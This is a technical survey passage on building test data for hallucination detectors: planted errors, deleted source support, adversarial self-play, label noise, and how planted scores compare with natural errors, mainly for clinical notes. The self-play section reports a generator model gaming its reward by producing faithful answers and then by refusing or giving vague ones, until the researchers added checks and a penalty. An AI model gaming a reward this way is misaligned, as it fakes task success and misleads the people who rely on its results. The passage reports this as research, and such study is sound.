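A prompted model can choose a plausible wrong value and adjust the grammar around it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe this method most fully in *HAD*. They defined 11 error types and decided by hand which of them could occur in each kind of task. For each type, they sampled 10,000 correct items and asked GPT-4o for five altered versions of each. The prompt contained the definition of the error type and three examples, which they redrew for each item to vary the errors.

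GPT-4o then checked the results against written criteria. Some applied to every error type, such as that the marked span must contain an error and the rest of the text must not. Others applied to a single type. For example, the input alone had to be enough to refute a contradiction, while baseless information had to be absent from the input without conflicting with it. The pass rate was 82.3%, and 90,088 altered texts remained. Since 82.3% of 110,000 items is about 90,500, the final set seems to include roughly one version per item rather than all five.

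Only those two types, contradiction and baseless information, are clearly failures of faithfulness. Four others concern facts about the world, and the rest include omissions, repetition and ignored instructions. A hospital that reused the whole set would train a detector to flag many errors that are not failures of faithfulness. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that each text has only one error span, whereas real outputs often have several.

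Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues at Airbus (*ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025) competed in Mu-SHROOM, where the task was to mark the false parts of answers. The organisers supplied a small labelled set for validation but no labelled training data. Kobus and colleagues took questions from a public multilingual collection, retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write a correct answer to each question and then insert an error. This gave them about 48,000 samples, 12,000 each in English, German, Spanish and French.

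They used the samples to train a small model with 3 billion parameters. The score was intersection over union, which is the length of text that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the length that either marked. The small model and Gemini 1.5 Pro both averaged 0.54 across the four languages when given Wikipedia passages to check against, though the small model was well ahead in French (0.63 to 0.50) and well behind in Spanish (0.39 to 0.53). This is still a good result for a team that started with no training data, because the test used answers from real models, labelled by people.

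For medical summaries, *MedHal* (2025) uses a narrower edit. A model receives only one sentence from the summary, so it cannot change the rest. It rewrites that sentence to contradict the source, and the altered sentence replaces the original in the summary. The original sentence then serves as the explanation of the error.

At the other extreme, a model can rewrite an entire answer. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* to test CHECK, their system for detecting false medical statements. GPT-4o answered questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic medical conversations, then rewrote each answer to make it false while keeping the structure and style. This labels the whole answer but doesn't mark which spans are false.

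GPT-4o was also very good at recognising these rewrites. The researchers showed it each answer with five rephrasings of the question and took its most common verdict, which was right 96.2% of the time. CHECK reached 98.4% by comparing the probabilities that several Llama models assigned to each word. Such a high baseline leaves little room to show that one detector is better than another. It is probably this high because a model told to falsify a whole answer makes errors that are much easier to notice than one changed dose.

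Qiu and colleagues tried to control the difficulty of the errors in their benchmark, HaluCheck, by prompting models to plant obvious, moderate or subtle ones. For example, an obvious edit changes a band's nationality from Israeli to Norwegian, while a subtle one changes 29 weeks in the music charts to 28. They used three models from different companies so that a detector could not succeed by learning the patterns of just one. That risk may be modest, since detectors in *HalluPeer* (2026) scored about as well on errors planted by two unfamiliar models.

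HaluCheck was hard for the 14 models that Qiu and colleagues tested. The errors in the English text are factual, and the models had no source to consult. The best accuracy on this text was 84.9%, and most models scored between 50% and 72%. The agent logs test faithfulness because they contain the evidence. The best accuracy on the logs was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, compared with about 50% for guessing.

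### Removing the support

A team can also leave the output alone and change the source. In the ramipril transcript, the doctor says, "That's clear, no wheeze." If the team deletes those words, the note's third sentence, "Chest clear on auscultation, with no wheeze", becomes unsupported. That sentence is still exactly what the system wrote, so it contains no trace of an edit.

*From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a pipeline called the Hallucination Diagnosis Generator. The pipeline starts with Wikipedia articles, and models write tasks and answers for them. It then deletes the details that an answer depends on, or adds material that makes the relevant facts harder to find. It also alters some answers directly, for example by changing "red rose" to "pink rose" or breaking one step in a chain of reasoning.

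Deleting a source passage makes a claim unsupported only if nothing else in the source supports it. If the team removes the patient's line about taking ramipril, 5 mg once a day, but the doctor later says that ramipril can cause a cough and decides to stop it, the reader can still infer that the patient takes the drug. Only the dose and frequency have lost their support, so a label covering the whole claim would be too broad. Someone has to search the rest of the source for the same fact, which is easy in a short consultation and hard in a 200-page contract. Deletion also can't produce contradictions, only claims that the source doesn't mention.

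Another edit in the pipeline makes a number vaguer, such as by changing "3,900 people" to "nearly 4,000 people". Liu and colleagues describe the result as plausible but not strictly faithful, and they apply the edit only to summaries. That rounding would be acceptable in a newspaper but might not be to a financial analyst. A team has to decide whether such edits count as errors before planting them, because a detector trained on them will learn to apply the same rule.

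The finished dataset has 18,453 samples, of which 5,999 contain a hallucination. Liu and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter detector, which they tested on seven public datasets. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated items and the F1 for supported ones. The detector's average score rose from 76.7 to 79.7 after training. Qwen3-32B, the larger model that had planted the errors, scored 81.7 with no special training but took about 2.2 times as long to run.

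Withholding the source before the model writes differs from planting errors because the model makes its own errors, which somebody still has to label. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had a Llama model answer 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. When the model had only the trial's title, 31% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 0.3% when it had a structured summary. The second figure is flattering because the model judge checked the answers against the same collection of summaries. The researchers then trained CHECK on correct answers that came mostly from the summaries and false ones that came mostly from the titles. CHECK may therefore have learned, in part, to recognize how a model writes when it has little information.

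### Training a generator against the detector

A fixed prompt produces errors of fixed difficulty, so a detector trained on them eventually stops improving. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also training the model that plants the errors. The method starts with two copies of one small model. One copy, the detector, learns from human labels in RAGTruth. The other, the generator, reads a question and its supporting passages and writes a plausible wrong answer.

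The detector examines each wrong answer ten times, with some randomness in its verdicts. If *r* is the share of attempts in which it catches the error, the generator's reward is

reward = 1 − *r* if *r* > 0, and 0 if *r* = 0.

The generator receives a reward of 0.8 for an error that the detector catches twice in ten attempts. It receives nothing for an error that the detector always catches, or for one that it never catches, because the detector would have little chance of learning from the latter. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then pushes the generator towards errors that are hard but possible to detect. The detector trains on the new errors, and the cycle repeats.

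This reward has a serious loophole, because the easiest way for the generator to score well is to stop making errors. The system labels everything the generator writes as hallucinated. The detector usually passes a faithful answer, and the system then counts that as a missed hallucination and rewards the generator for it.

Yang and colleagues closed the loophole with two tests. An answer can earn a reward only if it lacks the known correct answer to the question, or if it names a person, place or thing that appears in neither the question nor the passages. The generator then found another trick, which was to refuse or to answer so vaguely that the text was neither right nor wrong, so they added a penalty for that. They generated answers to 500 questions with each version and read ten from each:

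| Version | Real hallucinations among the ten | Answers with a positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests and the penalty | 90% | 91 of 500 |
| Tests only | 70% | 277 of 500 |
| Penalty only | 0% | 500 of 500 |
| Neither | 0% | 500 of 500 |

With only ten answers, nine real errors are consistent with a true rate between about 56% and nearly 100%, but the drop to zero is too large to be due to sampling. The paper also reports an average reward of exactly 1 for the two versions without the tests. The published formula can't produce that average with ten attempts, so those runs may have used a different rule.

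The benefit of training the generator appeared in the second round of self-play. Yang and colleagues measured the detector on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets of outputs labelled for faithfulness, where it scored 82.5 before self-play. After one round, it scored about the same with a trained generator (83.8) as with a fixed one (83.3). After two rounds, it scored 84.4 with the trained generator. With the fixed one, it fell to 73.6, below its starting score, because it had kept training on the same easy errors.

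The method depends on questions with known answers. A clinical note has no answer key, so a hospital would need a substitute, such as a structured list of each patient's drugs and doses. The hospital would also need some human labels to train the first detector.

### Edits that plant no error

When an edit fails to introduce an error, a faithful text ends up labeled "hallucinated". This usually happens because the model rephrases without changing the meaning, or replaces a detail with something vaguer that is still true, as in the rejected candidates for the ramipril note. If the model changes too much, the text does contain an error, but the span label is wrong.

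Failed edits lower a detector's measured sensitivity. Let *f* be the share of planted edits that are not really errors, and suppose the detector treats them like any other supported text. Then

measured sensitivity = (1 − *f*) × sensitivity + *f* × (1 − specificity).

If 15% of the edits meant to plant errors leave the text correct, a detector with a true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% will have a measured sensitivity of 77%. The team might spend weeks trying to fix apparent misses in which the detector had correctly accepted the text.

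Simple software catches some of these failures. It can confirm that the text changed, that the change lies inside the recorded span, and that the new value still differs from the old one after the software converts units and drug names to a standard form. A second model can then read the source, the original and the altered version and judge whether the meaning changed. This is much easier than detecting the error in the altered version alone, because comparing the two versions shows where the change is.

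Qiu and colleagues used a stricter filter, keeping a sample only if all three of the models that planted errors scored it above a threshold. They then inspected 100 samples from each part of HaluCheck by hand. In the text portion, about 98% of the edits were valid. The rates were lower for agent logs, at 92.2% in English and 84.1% in Chinese, probably because an edit to one turn of a long log can go wrong in more ways.

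Human reviewers may reject many planted errors. To build a test set, Xu and colleagues sampled 1,240 of theirs, and two of the researchers judged each one independently. Only 66.4% passed. Some of the failures were real errors of the wrong type, so the share with no error at all was presumably below 33.6%. The order of the steps suggests that the samples had already passed the automatic filter. If so, GPT-4o had let through many edits that the researchers then rejected. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so a current one would probably do better, and a team can check this by reading a hundred of its own edits.

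A strict filter made of models tends to discard the errors those models miss, which are the errors a team most wants in its test set. The risk is greatest when the filter includes ordinary detectors. Liu and colleagues settled their labels by combining the outputs of four models. Two of them, Lynx and MiniCheck, are hallucination detectors, and a third, Qwen3-32B, had planted the errors. If most of the models missed an error, it could have dropped out of the dataset or received the wrong label. Sending disagreements to a human reviewer would keep more of the difficult cases.

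### Natural errors in the clean half

The unaltered text can be wrong too. If nobody had removed "no known drug allergies" from the ramipril note, the negative example would have contained a real hallucination, and a detector that correctly flagged it would have been scored as giving a false positive. The altered copy would have the same problem at the span level, because only the dose would be labeled as an error.

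How much this matters depends on the unit. Let *g* be the share of supposedly clean units that contain a natural error. Then

measured specificity = (1 − *g*) × specificity + *g* × (1 − sensitivity).

Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences in the notes they studied were hallucinated. If a team used sentences from such notes as clean examples without checking them, a detector with a true specificity of 95% and sensitivity of 90% would have a measured specificity of 94%. Perhaps 30% of whole notes would contain an error, so an equally good detector scored on whole notes would have a measured specificity of about 70%. A team that plants errors in unchecked notes should therefore label and score single sentences.

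Text written by people can also contain unsupported facts. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts read 100 summaries that doctors had written for their patients and marked the facts that the available record did not support. The researchers then removed or replaced those facts by hand to make a clean version. Many such facts may well be true, because a doctor who has met the patient knows things that aren't in the record. But a model that stated them when given only that record would be hallucinating.

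Missing records add to this. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) examines summaries of hospital stays from the MIMIC collection, whose notes do not cover time outside intensive care. It measures the share of each summary's medical terms that are missing from the available notes. The best-supported summaries had more notes, and more kinds of notes, to draw on.

The same comparison can screen clean text automatically. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) tests deleting either the sentence or the whole example when a summary names something that the source does not. Models trained on the cleaned news summaries hallucinated less, although the better option depended on the dataset.

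On the ramipril note, this check would catch the allergy line. It would also wrongly flag "auscultation", the medical word for what the doctor did. It would miss "fever" written for "no fever", because "fever" appears in both texts. A reader, or at least a model that compares meanings, has to check negations and causes.

Yang and colleagues also needed clean answers for their detector. They had the base model answer strictly from the passages and filtered the results against the known correct answers. They didn't use the known answers themselves because these were only a few words long and looked nothing like a model's usual output, so a detector might have learned to treat short answers as faithful and long ones as unfaithful.

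### Training data and test data

Wrong labels do less damage in training than in testing. Xu and colleagues trained one detector on filtered errors and another on the same number of unfiltered ones. On their hand-checked test set, the macro F1 was 76.3 with filtering and 75.7 without. A detector trained on tens of thousands of examples can evidently perform almost as well with quite a few bad labels, at least when the mistakes are not all of one kind. In a test set, however, every wrong label directly affects the score. Xu and colleagues therefore repaired or discarded the third of their test errors that had failed inspection, which left 1,124 errors, and added an equal number of correct texts.

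Checking planted errors takes far less time than the roughly 168 hours a reader would need to find 100 natural errors of causality. If two-thirds of planted errors pass inspection, a team needs to check about 150 to get 100 good ones, which takes five hours at an assumed two minutes each. Reading the clean notes in full takes longer, but a team can use one clean note to create several errors.

The two sets also need different sources. If the same prompt and model produce both, a detector can score well on the test by recognising patterns in that model's output rather than by finding errors. Both versions of a note, and any other note from the same consultation, should go on the same side of the split, or the detector may recognise text from its training data.

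A good score on data similar to the training set can mislead. Qiu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 pairs from HaluCheck and tested them on other pairs from the same benchmark. Detection, localization and correction all improved. On datasets from other sources, training improved the models' results on Chinese text but worsened them on English text and agent logs. A team that ran only the first test would have deployed a detector without knowing about this decline.

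The safest arrangement is to train on planted errors and test on real ones. Lakara, Shi and Silavong did this at JPMorgan Chase in *Fence* (2026), with filters for two financial applications. The filters catch off-topic questions and attempts to override a system's instructions. These problems differ from hallucination but involve the same shortage of labelled examples. All the unsafe training examples were synthetic and all the safe ones came from real users, so a filter could have done well in training just by learning to recognise synthetic text.

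Lakara and colleagues reduced that risk by having a second model try to tell the synthetic queries from the real ones and explain its choices. They used the explanations to improve the generator's prompt. They then tested the filters only on real queries that people had labelled, where recognising synthetic text would not help. Macro F1 for off-topic questions was 0.66, compared with 0.45 when they trained on data from a single prompt without the feedback. That test set had just 46 off-topic questions and 154 acceptable ones, few enough that most teams could label them.

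## Whether planted errors stand in for real ones

Hallucinations in clinical notes are much rarer than the off-topic questions that Lakara and colleagues tested on, so a hospital will want to use planted errors for testing as well as training. This works only if a detector's score on planted errors predicts its score on natural ones.

### Natural errors in TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues, at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, found a very large gap between the two kinds of score. For natural errors, which models make without being told to, they used the question-answering part of RAGTruth and their own new set, TRIVIA+. For TRIVIA+, they took questions and reference passages from five public datasets, including web searches, trivia and medical papers on COVID-19. They kept only questions where a commercial model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer (a ROUGE score below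 0.1). Two smaller open models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions.

The filter may still have affected which errors got in. It would probably have excluded an answer that copies most of the reference wording but gets one date wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that their detectors did about equally well on answers with an overlap below 0.01 and on those between 0.01 and 0.1. Both groups lie below the cut-off, so the comparison can't show how the detectors would handle subtler errors.

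Eighteen annotators labelled the responses sentence by sentence. After two rounds of training, each was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed they were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected several votes on each item. For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each item, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then dropped the weakest annotators, using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement. Three annotators labelled each item in the rest of the data. A response counted as unfaithful if the majority label on any of its sentences was unfaithful, which gave 1,123 unfaithful responses out of 3,224.

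The planted errors came from HaluEval, for which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote incorrect answers on request. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model separately on each dataset and tested each version on a held-out part of the same dataset. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, using a prompt and no extra training. The table includes the area under the curve (AUC), which for the trained detector is the chance that it scores a random hallucinated response above a random supported one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the share of errors in the test set doesn't affect the AUC.

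| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of errors | Planted | Natural | Natural |
| Average source length, in characters | 344 | 1,300 | 9,300 |
| Share hallucinated in the test portion | 50% | about 18% | 35% |
| F1, trained detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| F1, judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| AUC, trained detector | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| AUC, judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

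The sets behind the drop in F1 from 0.996 to 0.67 differ in more than the origin of their errors, and Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing scores directly across such different benchmarks. The difference in the share of hallucinated responses alone accounts for a good part of the drop. If half the test responses had been hallucinated and the trained detectors had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, their F1 would have been about 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+.

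The trained detector also did worse on longer sources, with an F1 on TRIVIA+ of 0.725 when the source was under 1,000 characters and 0.504 when it was over 5,000. Annotator mistakes probably lowered the scores on natural errors a little further. But none of this seems enough to explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.996.

The rest of the gap probably arose because the detector trained on HaluEval had learned something about how that dataset was made. Only that detector was nearly perfect on HaluEval. The judge, which had never seen the dataset, had no higher an AUC there than on RAGTruth, so HaluEval's errors were not especially easy for it. Chen and colleagues also plotted numerical representations of the responses. HaluEval's planted errors were separate from its correct answers, while the natural errors in the other two sets were mixed in with the correct ones.

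SelfCheckGPT's results don't fit this explanation. The method, which has a model answer a question several times and looks for disagreement, also needs no training, yet it caught planted errors more easily than real ones, with an AUC of about 0.91 on HaluEval but only 0.58 on RAGTruth.

The study also doesn't directly test whether planted errors can replace natural ones. Each detector was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, so the results don't show how the HaluEval detector would have done on RAGTruth. Chen and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

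### Real mistakes in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (2026) studies hallucinations in peer reviews of machine-learning papers, counting a statement as hallucinated if the paper doesn't support it. The researchers used a model to plant errors in human-written reviews, then trained detectors on the results. Separately, two experts compared 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews with the corresponding papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found real hallucinations in 20 of the reviews (1.7%).

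A detector based on Qwen3-32B, trained only on planted errors from a different conference, flagged all 20 reviews with errors. It also flagged 252 of the other 1,141 reviews, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Counted by review, its precision was therefore 7.4% (20 of 272). Precision was also low in a second check, where experts inspected 200 reviews or passages that a detector had flagged in a larger collection and confirmed 11 hallucinations (5.5%).

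The detectors were also tested on planted errors in reviews from the same conference, so we can see how well one test predicted the other. The table's false-positive rates for planted errors are calculated from the published accuracy, assuming that half the reviews contained an error.

| Detector | Planted errors caught | False-positive rate, planted test | Real errors caught | False-positive rate, real reviews |
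|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 61% | about 35% | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 85% | about 13% | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 87% | about 11% | 16 of 20 | 23.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no extra training | 92% | about 80% | 20 of 20 | 33.0% |

Training helped Qwen3-32B on both tests, but the planted test greatly overstated the gain. On real errors, the untrained model already caught nearly every one, and training removed only about a quarter of its false alarms. The planted test also ranked the small trained model slightly ahead of the large one, but the large one caught four more of the real errors. The prompts or excerpts may have differed between the two tests, and there were only 20 errors, so only the biggest differences in the table mean much.

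Claude Opus 4.7 had no training on planted errors, and it caught 17 of the 20 errors with three false alarms, a precision of 85%. An editor who wanted every error and could read 272 reviews would still prefer the trained detector, since it saves reading the other 889. Most hospitals would probably prefer Claude Opus 4.7 because it raises so few false alarms.

The perfect score calls for caution for two reasons. First, twenty out of twenty is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 83%. Second, *HalluPeer* treats the real errors as the reviewers' own mistakes, so they occurred naturally but did not come from a model. One reviewer wrote "phi-3" for a model called Phi-2, and another asked why the threshold was 0.5 when it was actually 0.2. These errors look a lot like the single-detail swaps that people plant on purpose, but a model that misreads a long consultation may make quite different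 ones.

### False citations and mistranslations

Natural errors are scarce in other fields too. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a set of 2,526 bibliography entries for testing software that detects false citations, which are factuality errors. Most of the false entries were made by altering real ones, and only 108 came from published papers. More than half of those 108 are complete inventions with plausible details. The false citations from published papers also usually contain several errors at once, which is rare among the altered ones.

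The correct and false entries in this set differ in ways that have little to do with whether a citation is true. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on surface features, such as field length and number of authors, and gave it no way to look anything up. It caught 47% of the entries that misdescribe a real publication while flagging only 4.5% of the correct ones. They attribute much of this to how they made the set, since most of the false entries are software edits and nearly all the correct ones come from real bibliographies.

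That test compares false entries with correct ones, so it doesn't show whether planted false citations resemble real ones. Because there are so few real examples, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the detectors that do best on planted citations will also do best on real ones.

Machine translation researchers have disagreed for several years about whether planted errors can stand in for real ones. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues introduced a method of corrupting good sentences to train a detector. According to *Fact over Fiction*, Guerreiro and colleagues objected in 2023 that planted errors are fundamentally different from the ones translation systems make. They also found that the probability a system assigned to its own translation, a very simple signal, often worked about as well as much more complex methods.

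*Fact over Fiction* (2026) itself returns to planted errors, for Sinhala-to-English translation, because nobody had labelled any natural ones for that language pair. Its detector had an AUC of 0.97 on planted errors, compared with 0.88 for the translation system's own probability, and adding the probability to the detector didn't help. This result doesn't contradict Guerreiro and colleagues, who were describing natural errors, and the objection from 2023 still stands. All the planted errors were edits to the English text, so none came from a system misreading Sinhala. The detector was never tested on labelled natural errors, and the paper describes its performance on them as unverified.

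### Why the two scores differ

A model that plants errors leaves traces of its own writing style. Suppose a clinic's software always writes "od" for "once a day", and the model that plants dose errors writes "once daily". A detector can then flag every altered note by that wording, without checking the dose. The planted errors in HaluEval may differ from the correct answers in a similar way, and the altered citations also have surface features that set them apart.

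Planted errors can also be too obvious. When GPT-4o rewrote whole medical answers to make them false, it could then recognise nearly all of them. In other cases, planted errors are harder to catch than real ones. In the peer reviews, Qwen3-32B without training caught 61% of the planted errors and 95% of the real ones. A team therefore can't assume its detector will do worse in production than in the planted test.

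The mix of error types is easier to correct. The table's natural errors are the 191 that Asgari and colleagues found, and its sensitivities are invented.

| Type | Natural errors | Detector's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | 95% |
| Negation | 56 | 90% |
| Context | 33 | 60% |
| Causality | 20 | 40% |

If a team plants the same number of each type of error, it will measure an average sensitivity of 71%. On the natural mix, the same detector would catch 82% of errors. A team that knows roughly how common each type is can weight its results to match. Weighting doesn't help if a planted negation error is easier to catch than a natural one.

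The most predictable difference comes from balanced classes, which inflated precision in the earlier example of 1,000 sentences. In general, if *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is prevalence, then

precision = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 90% when half the sentences are hallucinated. When 1.5% are hallucinated, 10,000 sentences contain 150 errors and 9,850 supported sentences. The detector catches 135 of the errors and wrongly flags 985 supported sentences, so its precision is 12%. Its specificity would have to be 98.6% for half its flags to be right at the same sensitivity.

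A test set with balanced classes can also make the wrong detector look best. On the citation benchmark, where about 54% of the main test entries are false, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.63. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the false entries but also flagged 70% of the correct ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% and flagged 5%. Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of false citations at a conference. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3.2 would raise about 38 false alarms for each false citation it caught, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about five.

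A threshold chosen on balanced data causes a similar problem. The Sinhala detector did best on its validation data when it flagged any sentence with even one word that looked wrong. That rule makes sense when half the sentences contain an error, but according to the paper, it flags too many sentences in real translations.

### Tests of realism

A team can check for several of these problems before it relies on a planted set. The most direct check is to train a classifier to tell planted errors from natural ones. The team should give it only the output and match the two groups on error type, length and department. Otherwise, the classifier may separate them by an irrelevant difference, such as the natural errors all coming from cardiology. If it does well, the team can look at which words it relied on and change the prompt that plants the errors. If it does no better than chance, that is mildly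 reassuring, but a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed in a small test. With 50 planted and 50 natural errors, guessing usually gives between 40 and 60 right answers.

Teams can also check the planted set without any natural errors by training a detector on it without access to the sources. In the ramipril consultation, the patient said 5 mg, but the note alone doesn't show whether 5 mg or 10 mg is correct. A detector that can't see the transcript should therefore do little better than guess. If it does much better, the planting process has left cues in the text that mark the errors.

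*Fact over Fiction* shows that the result of this check depends on whether the detector is retrained. When the researchers removed the Sinhala text from a detector that had trained with it, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.51, which is about chance. This shows that the detector had been using the source, but not that the English text was free of clues. A new detector trained without the source had an AUC of 0.85, so the English alone contained some clues, probably because some of the substituted words read oddly. The researchers also paired correct translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences. The original detector flagged all of these, compared with 4.5% when the sentences matched, so it could catch at least this extreme kind of error without help from odd English.

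A team can also plant a second batch of errors with a different model. The *HalluPeer* detector did about as well on errors from two other models, so it probably had not learned patterns specific to one model. It may still have learned to spot model-written sentences in human-written reviews, since the errors from all three models would share that trait. This problem is smaller for clinical notes that a model wrote in the first place.

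None of these checks can replace a small set of natural errors kept for testing. At the optimistic reading speed used earlier, finding 30 would take one clinician about five hours. If a detector catches 24 of the 30, its true sensitivity is probably between 63% and 90%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that a score of 99% on planted errors was misleading. The team should run several detectors on both sets to see whether they at least rank in the same order.

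If clinicians look for natural errors only in passages that a detector flagged, the set will contain only errors that this detector catches, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. The experts who read the peer reviews avoided this by working without the detector's output. The team should also choose the detector's threshold on data outside the evaluation set. Chen and colleagues chose theirs on the test data, which they acknowledge may have inflated their F1 scores.

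### Measurements that planted errors support

Planted errors are good for finding specific weaknesses. If a detector misses 40 out of 50 altered doses that a clinician has confirmed are wrong, the hospital has learned something important, even if real errors don't look exactly like that. It can also rerun the planted set after every update to see whether the detector has become worse at catching altered doses or negations. The measured change may be much larger or smaller than the change in production, as it was for Qwen3-32B, but a sudden drop is worth investigating.

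The unaltered half of the set can measure specificity, as long as it consists of checked outputs from the system in use. Old or borrowed text may give a very different estimate. In the citation study, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the correct entries in the main set, but 76% of the correct entries for papers published after its training data ended. A detector for clinical notes might likewise flag correct statements about a new drug.

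Even with the right text, a team needs many supported sentences to measure specificity precisely enough. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 14 out of 1,000 supported sentences. Its true false-positive rate is probably between 0.8% and 2.3%. If its sensitivity is 90% and 1.5% of sentences are hallucinated, the detector's precision could be from about 37% to 62%.

A team can't use planted errors to measure how often a deployed system hallucinates, because the team chose how many to plant. Counting a detector's flags on production text doesn't give the rate either, because the detector also flags correct sentences. If 1.5% of sentences were hallucinated, a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 11.2% of them all.

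*Fact over Fiction* illustrates the difficulty. Its detector checked 1,485 translations from each of eight systems and flagged between 51 and 433 per system. The paper presents these counts as a sign of relative risk rather than as error rates, which is wise because the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct translations in the test with planted errors. At that rate, it would flag about 67 of 1,485 correct translations, so all 51 flags for the system with the fewest could be false alarms.

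## Provoking natural errors with constructed inputs

A team can also get natural errors without waiting for real users. It writes the inputs itself, such as scripted consultations or a list of questions, runs the actual system on them, and has reviewers label its outputs. A hospital can do this before launch, and it can send scripted consultations to outside reviewers when privacy rules prevent it from sharing real ones. However, labeling these outputs is no cheaper than labeling outputs from real use.

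### Acted and simulated consultations

The notes that clinicians checked for Asgari and colleagues came from mock consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial note-drafting products on a larger mix of 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 came from a set of US outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. They deliberately gave 30 of those scripts details that such products tend to mishandle. AI models then searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, including hallucinations and omissions, and tried to refute each finding.

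| Consultations | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|
| Recorded with actors, UK | 43.4% (99 of 228) |
| US outpatient visits | 28.3% (51 of 180) |
| Scripts with traps | 18.3% (22 of 120) |
| Scripts without traps | 13.5% (5 of 37) |

The rate of bad notes varied threefold with the input, even though the products were the same. The scripts with traps led to fewer bad notes than the recordings with actors, perhaps because people write tidier dialogue than they speak. A hospital that tests only on its own scripts may therefore underestimate how often a product writes bad notes.

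Some errors arise because the test gives the products no patient record, so they sometimes invent a name or a date. In many clinics, the record system would have supplied these details. Excluding these two kinds of error lowers the overall rate from 31.3% to 24.8%. Other errors are realistic and easy to provoke. Two of the three products wrote up a physical examination after a telephone call, so any hospital that offers telephone appointments should include some in its test.

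A language model can also play the patient. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), the simulated patient has the full case record, which is hidden from the system under test. Instructions about the patient's manner are separate from the clinical facts, so a team can make the same patient terse or rambling. The simulated patient can make mistakes, and the checklist in *VeriSim* (2026) covers symptoms that are not in the case, medically impossible claims, and diagnoses that only a doctor would know. An invented symptom does little harm to a faithfulness test if reviewers check the system's output against the transcript rather than the case record.

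### Questions from the organisation's own documents

The input to a retrieval-augmented system is a question, and a model can write thousands of questions from the documents the system will search. The team first picks the passages to base them on. Purely random picks can repeat the same passage many times, so *THaMES* (Liang, Arun and colleagues, 2024) gives each passage a weight of 1 ÷ (*c* + 1), where *c* is the number of times it has already been used. A passage used three times is a quarter as likely to be picked as an unused one.

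Next, a model writes a question and a reference answer from each passage, and software stores both with the document's identifier. The prompt can also describe who is asking. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026) has 5,872 generated questions, half from imagined novices and half from imagined experts. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) also uses prompts that call for some deliberately vague questions.

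Many of the results are unusable. Suppose an insurer's policy contains this invented clause: "Report water damage within 30 days of finding it. If the home was unoccupied, report it within 14 days." A model might write these five questions:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a time limit for reporting water damage?" | Discard | Trivial, since a model can guess "yes" without the policy |
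| "What is the second limit in this clause?" | Discard | A customer would not have the clause in front of them |
| "How much will you pay for a hotel during repairs?" | Set aside | The clause has no answer, but another document might |
| "How long do I have to report a leak?" | Set aside | Two possible answers, though customers will ask it |
| "A pipe burst while my holiday home was empty. How long do I have to report it?" | Keep | One answer, which depends on the exception |

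Two automatic checks catch most bad questions. A question is probably trivial if a model can answer it without the passage, and probably unanswerable or ambiguous if a second model can't reach the reference answer with the passage. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model grade whether the passages were necessary and sufficient, and whether the answer was correct and the only one possible.

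Another common filter keeps a question only if a search for it finds the passage it came from. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) calls this round-trip consistency and omits it to see how unfiltered questions perform. The filter can make a hallucination test less useful because it removes the questions on which the search fails, where the model must either say it can't answer or make something up.

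The insurer then asks its system the holiday-home question, and the system answers, "You have 14 days from the date the pipe burst." The clause counts the 14 days from the day the customer finds the damage, so a reviewer should mark "from the date the pipe burst" as a contradiction. A simple comparison with the reference answer would miss this error because the number matches. The reviewer also needs the passages the system retrieved, in case the search missed this clause and the model produced the 14 days without it.

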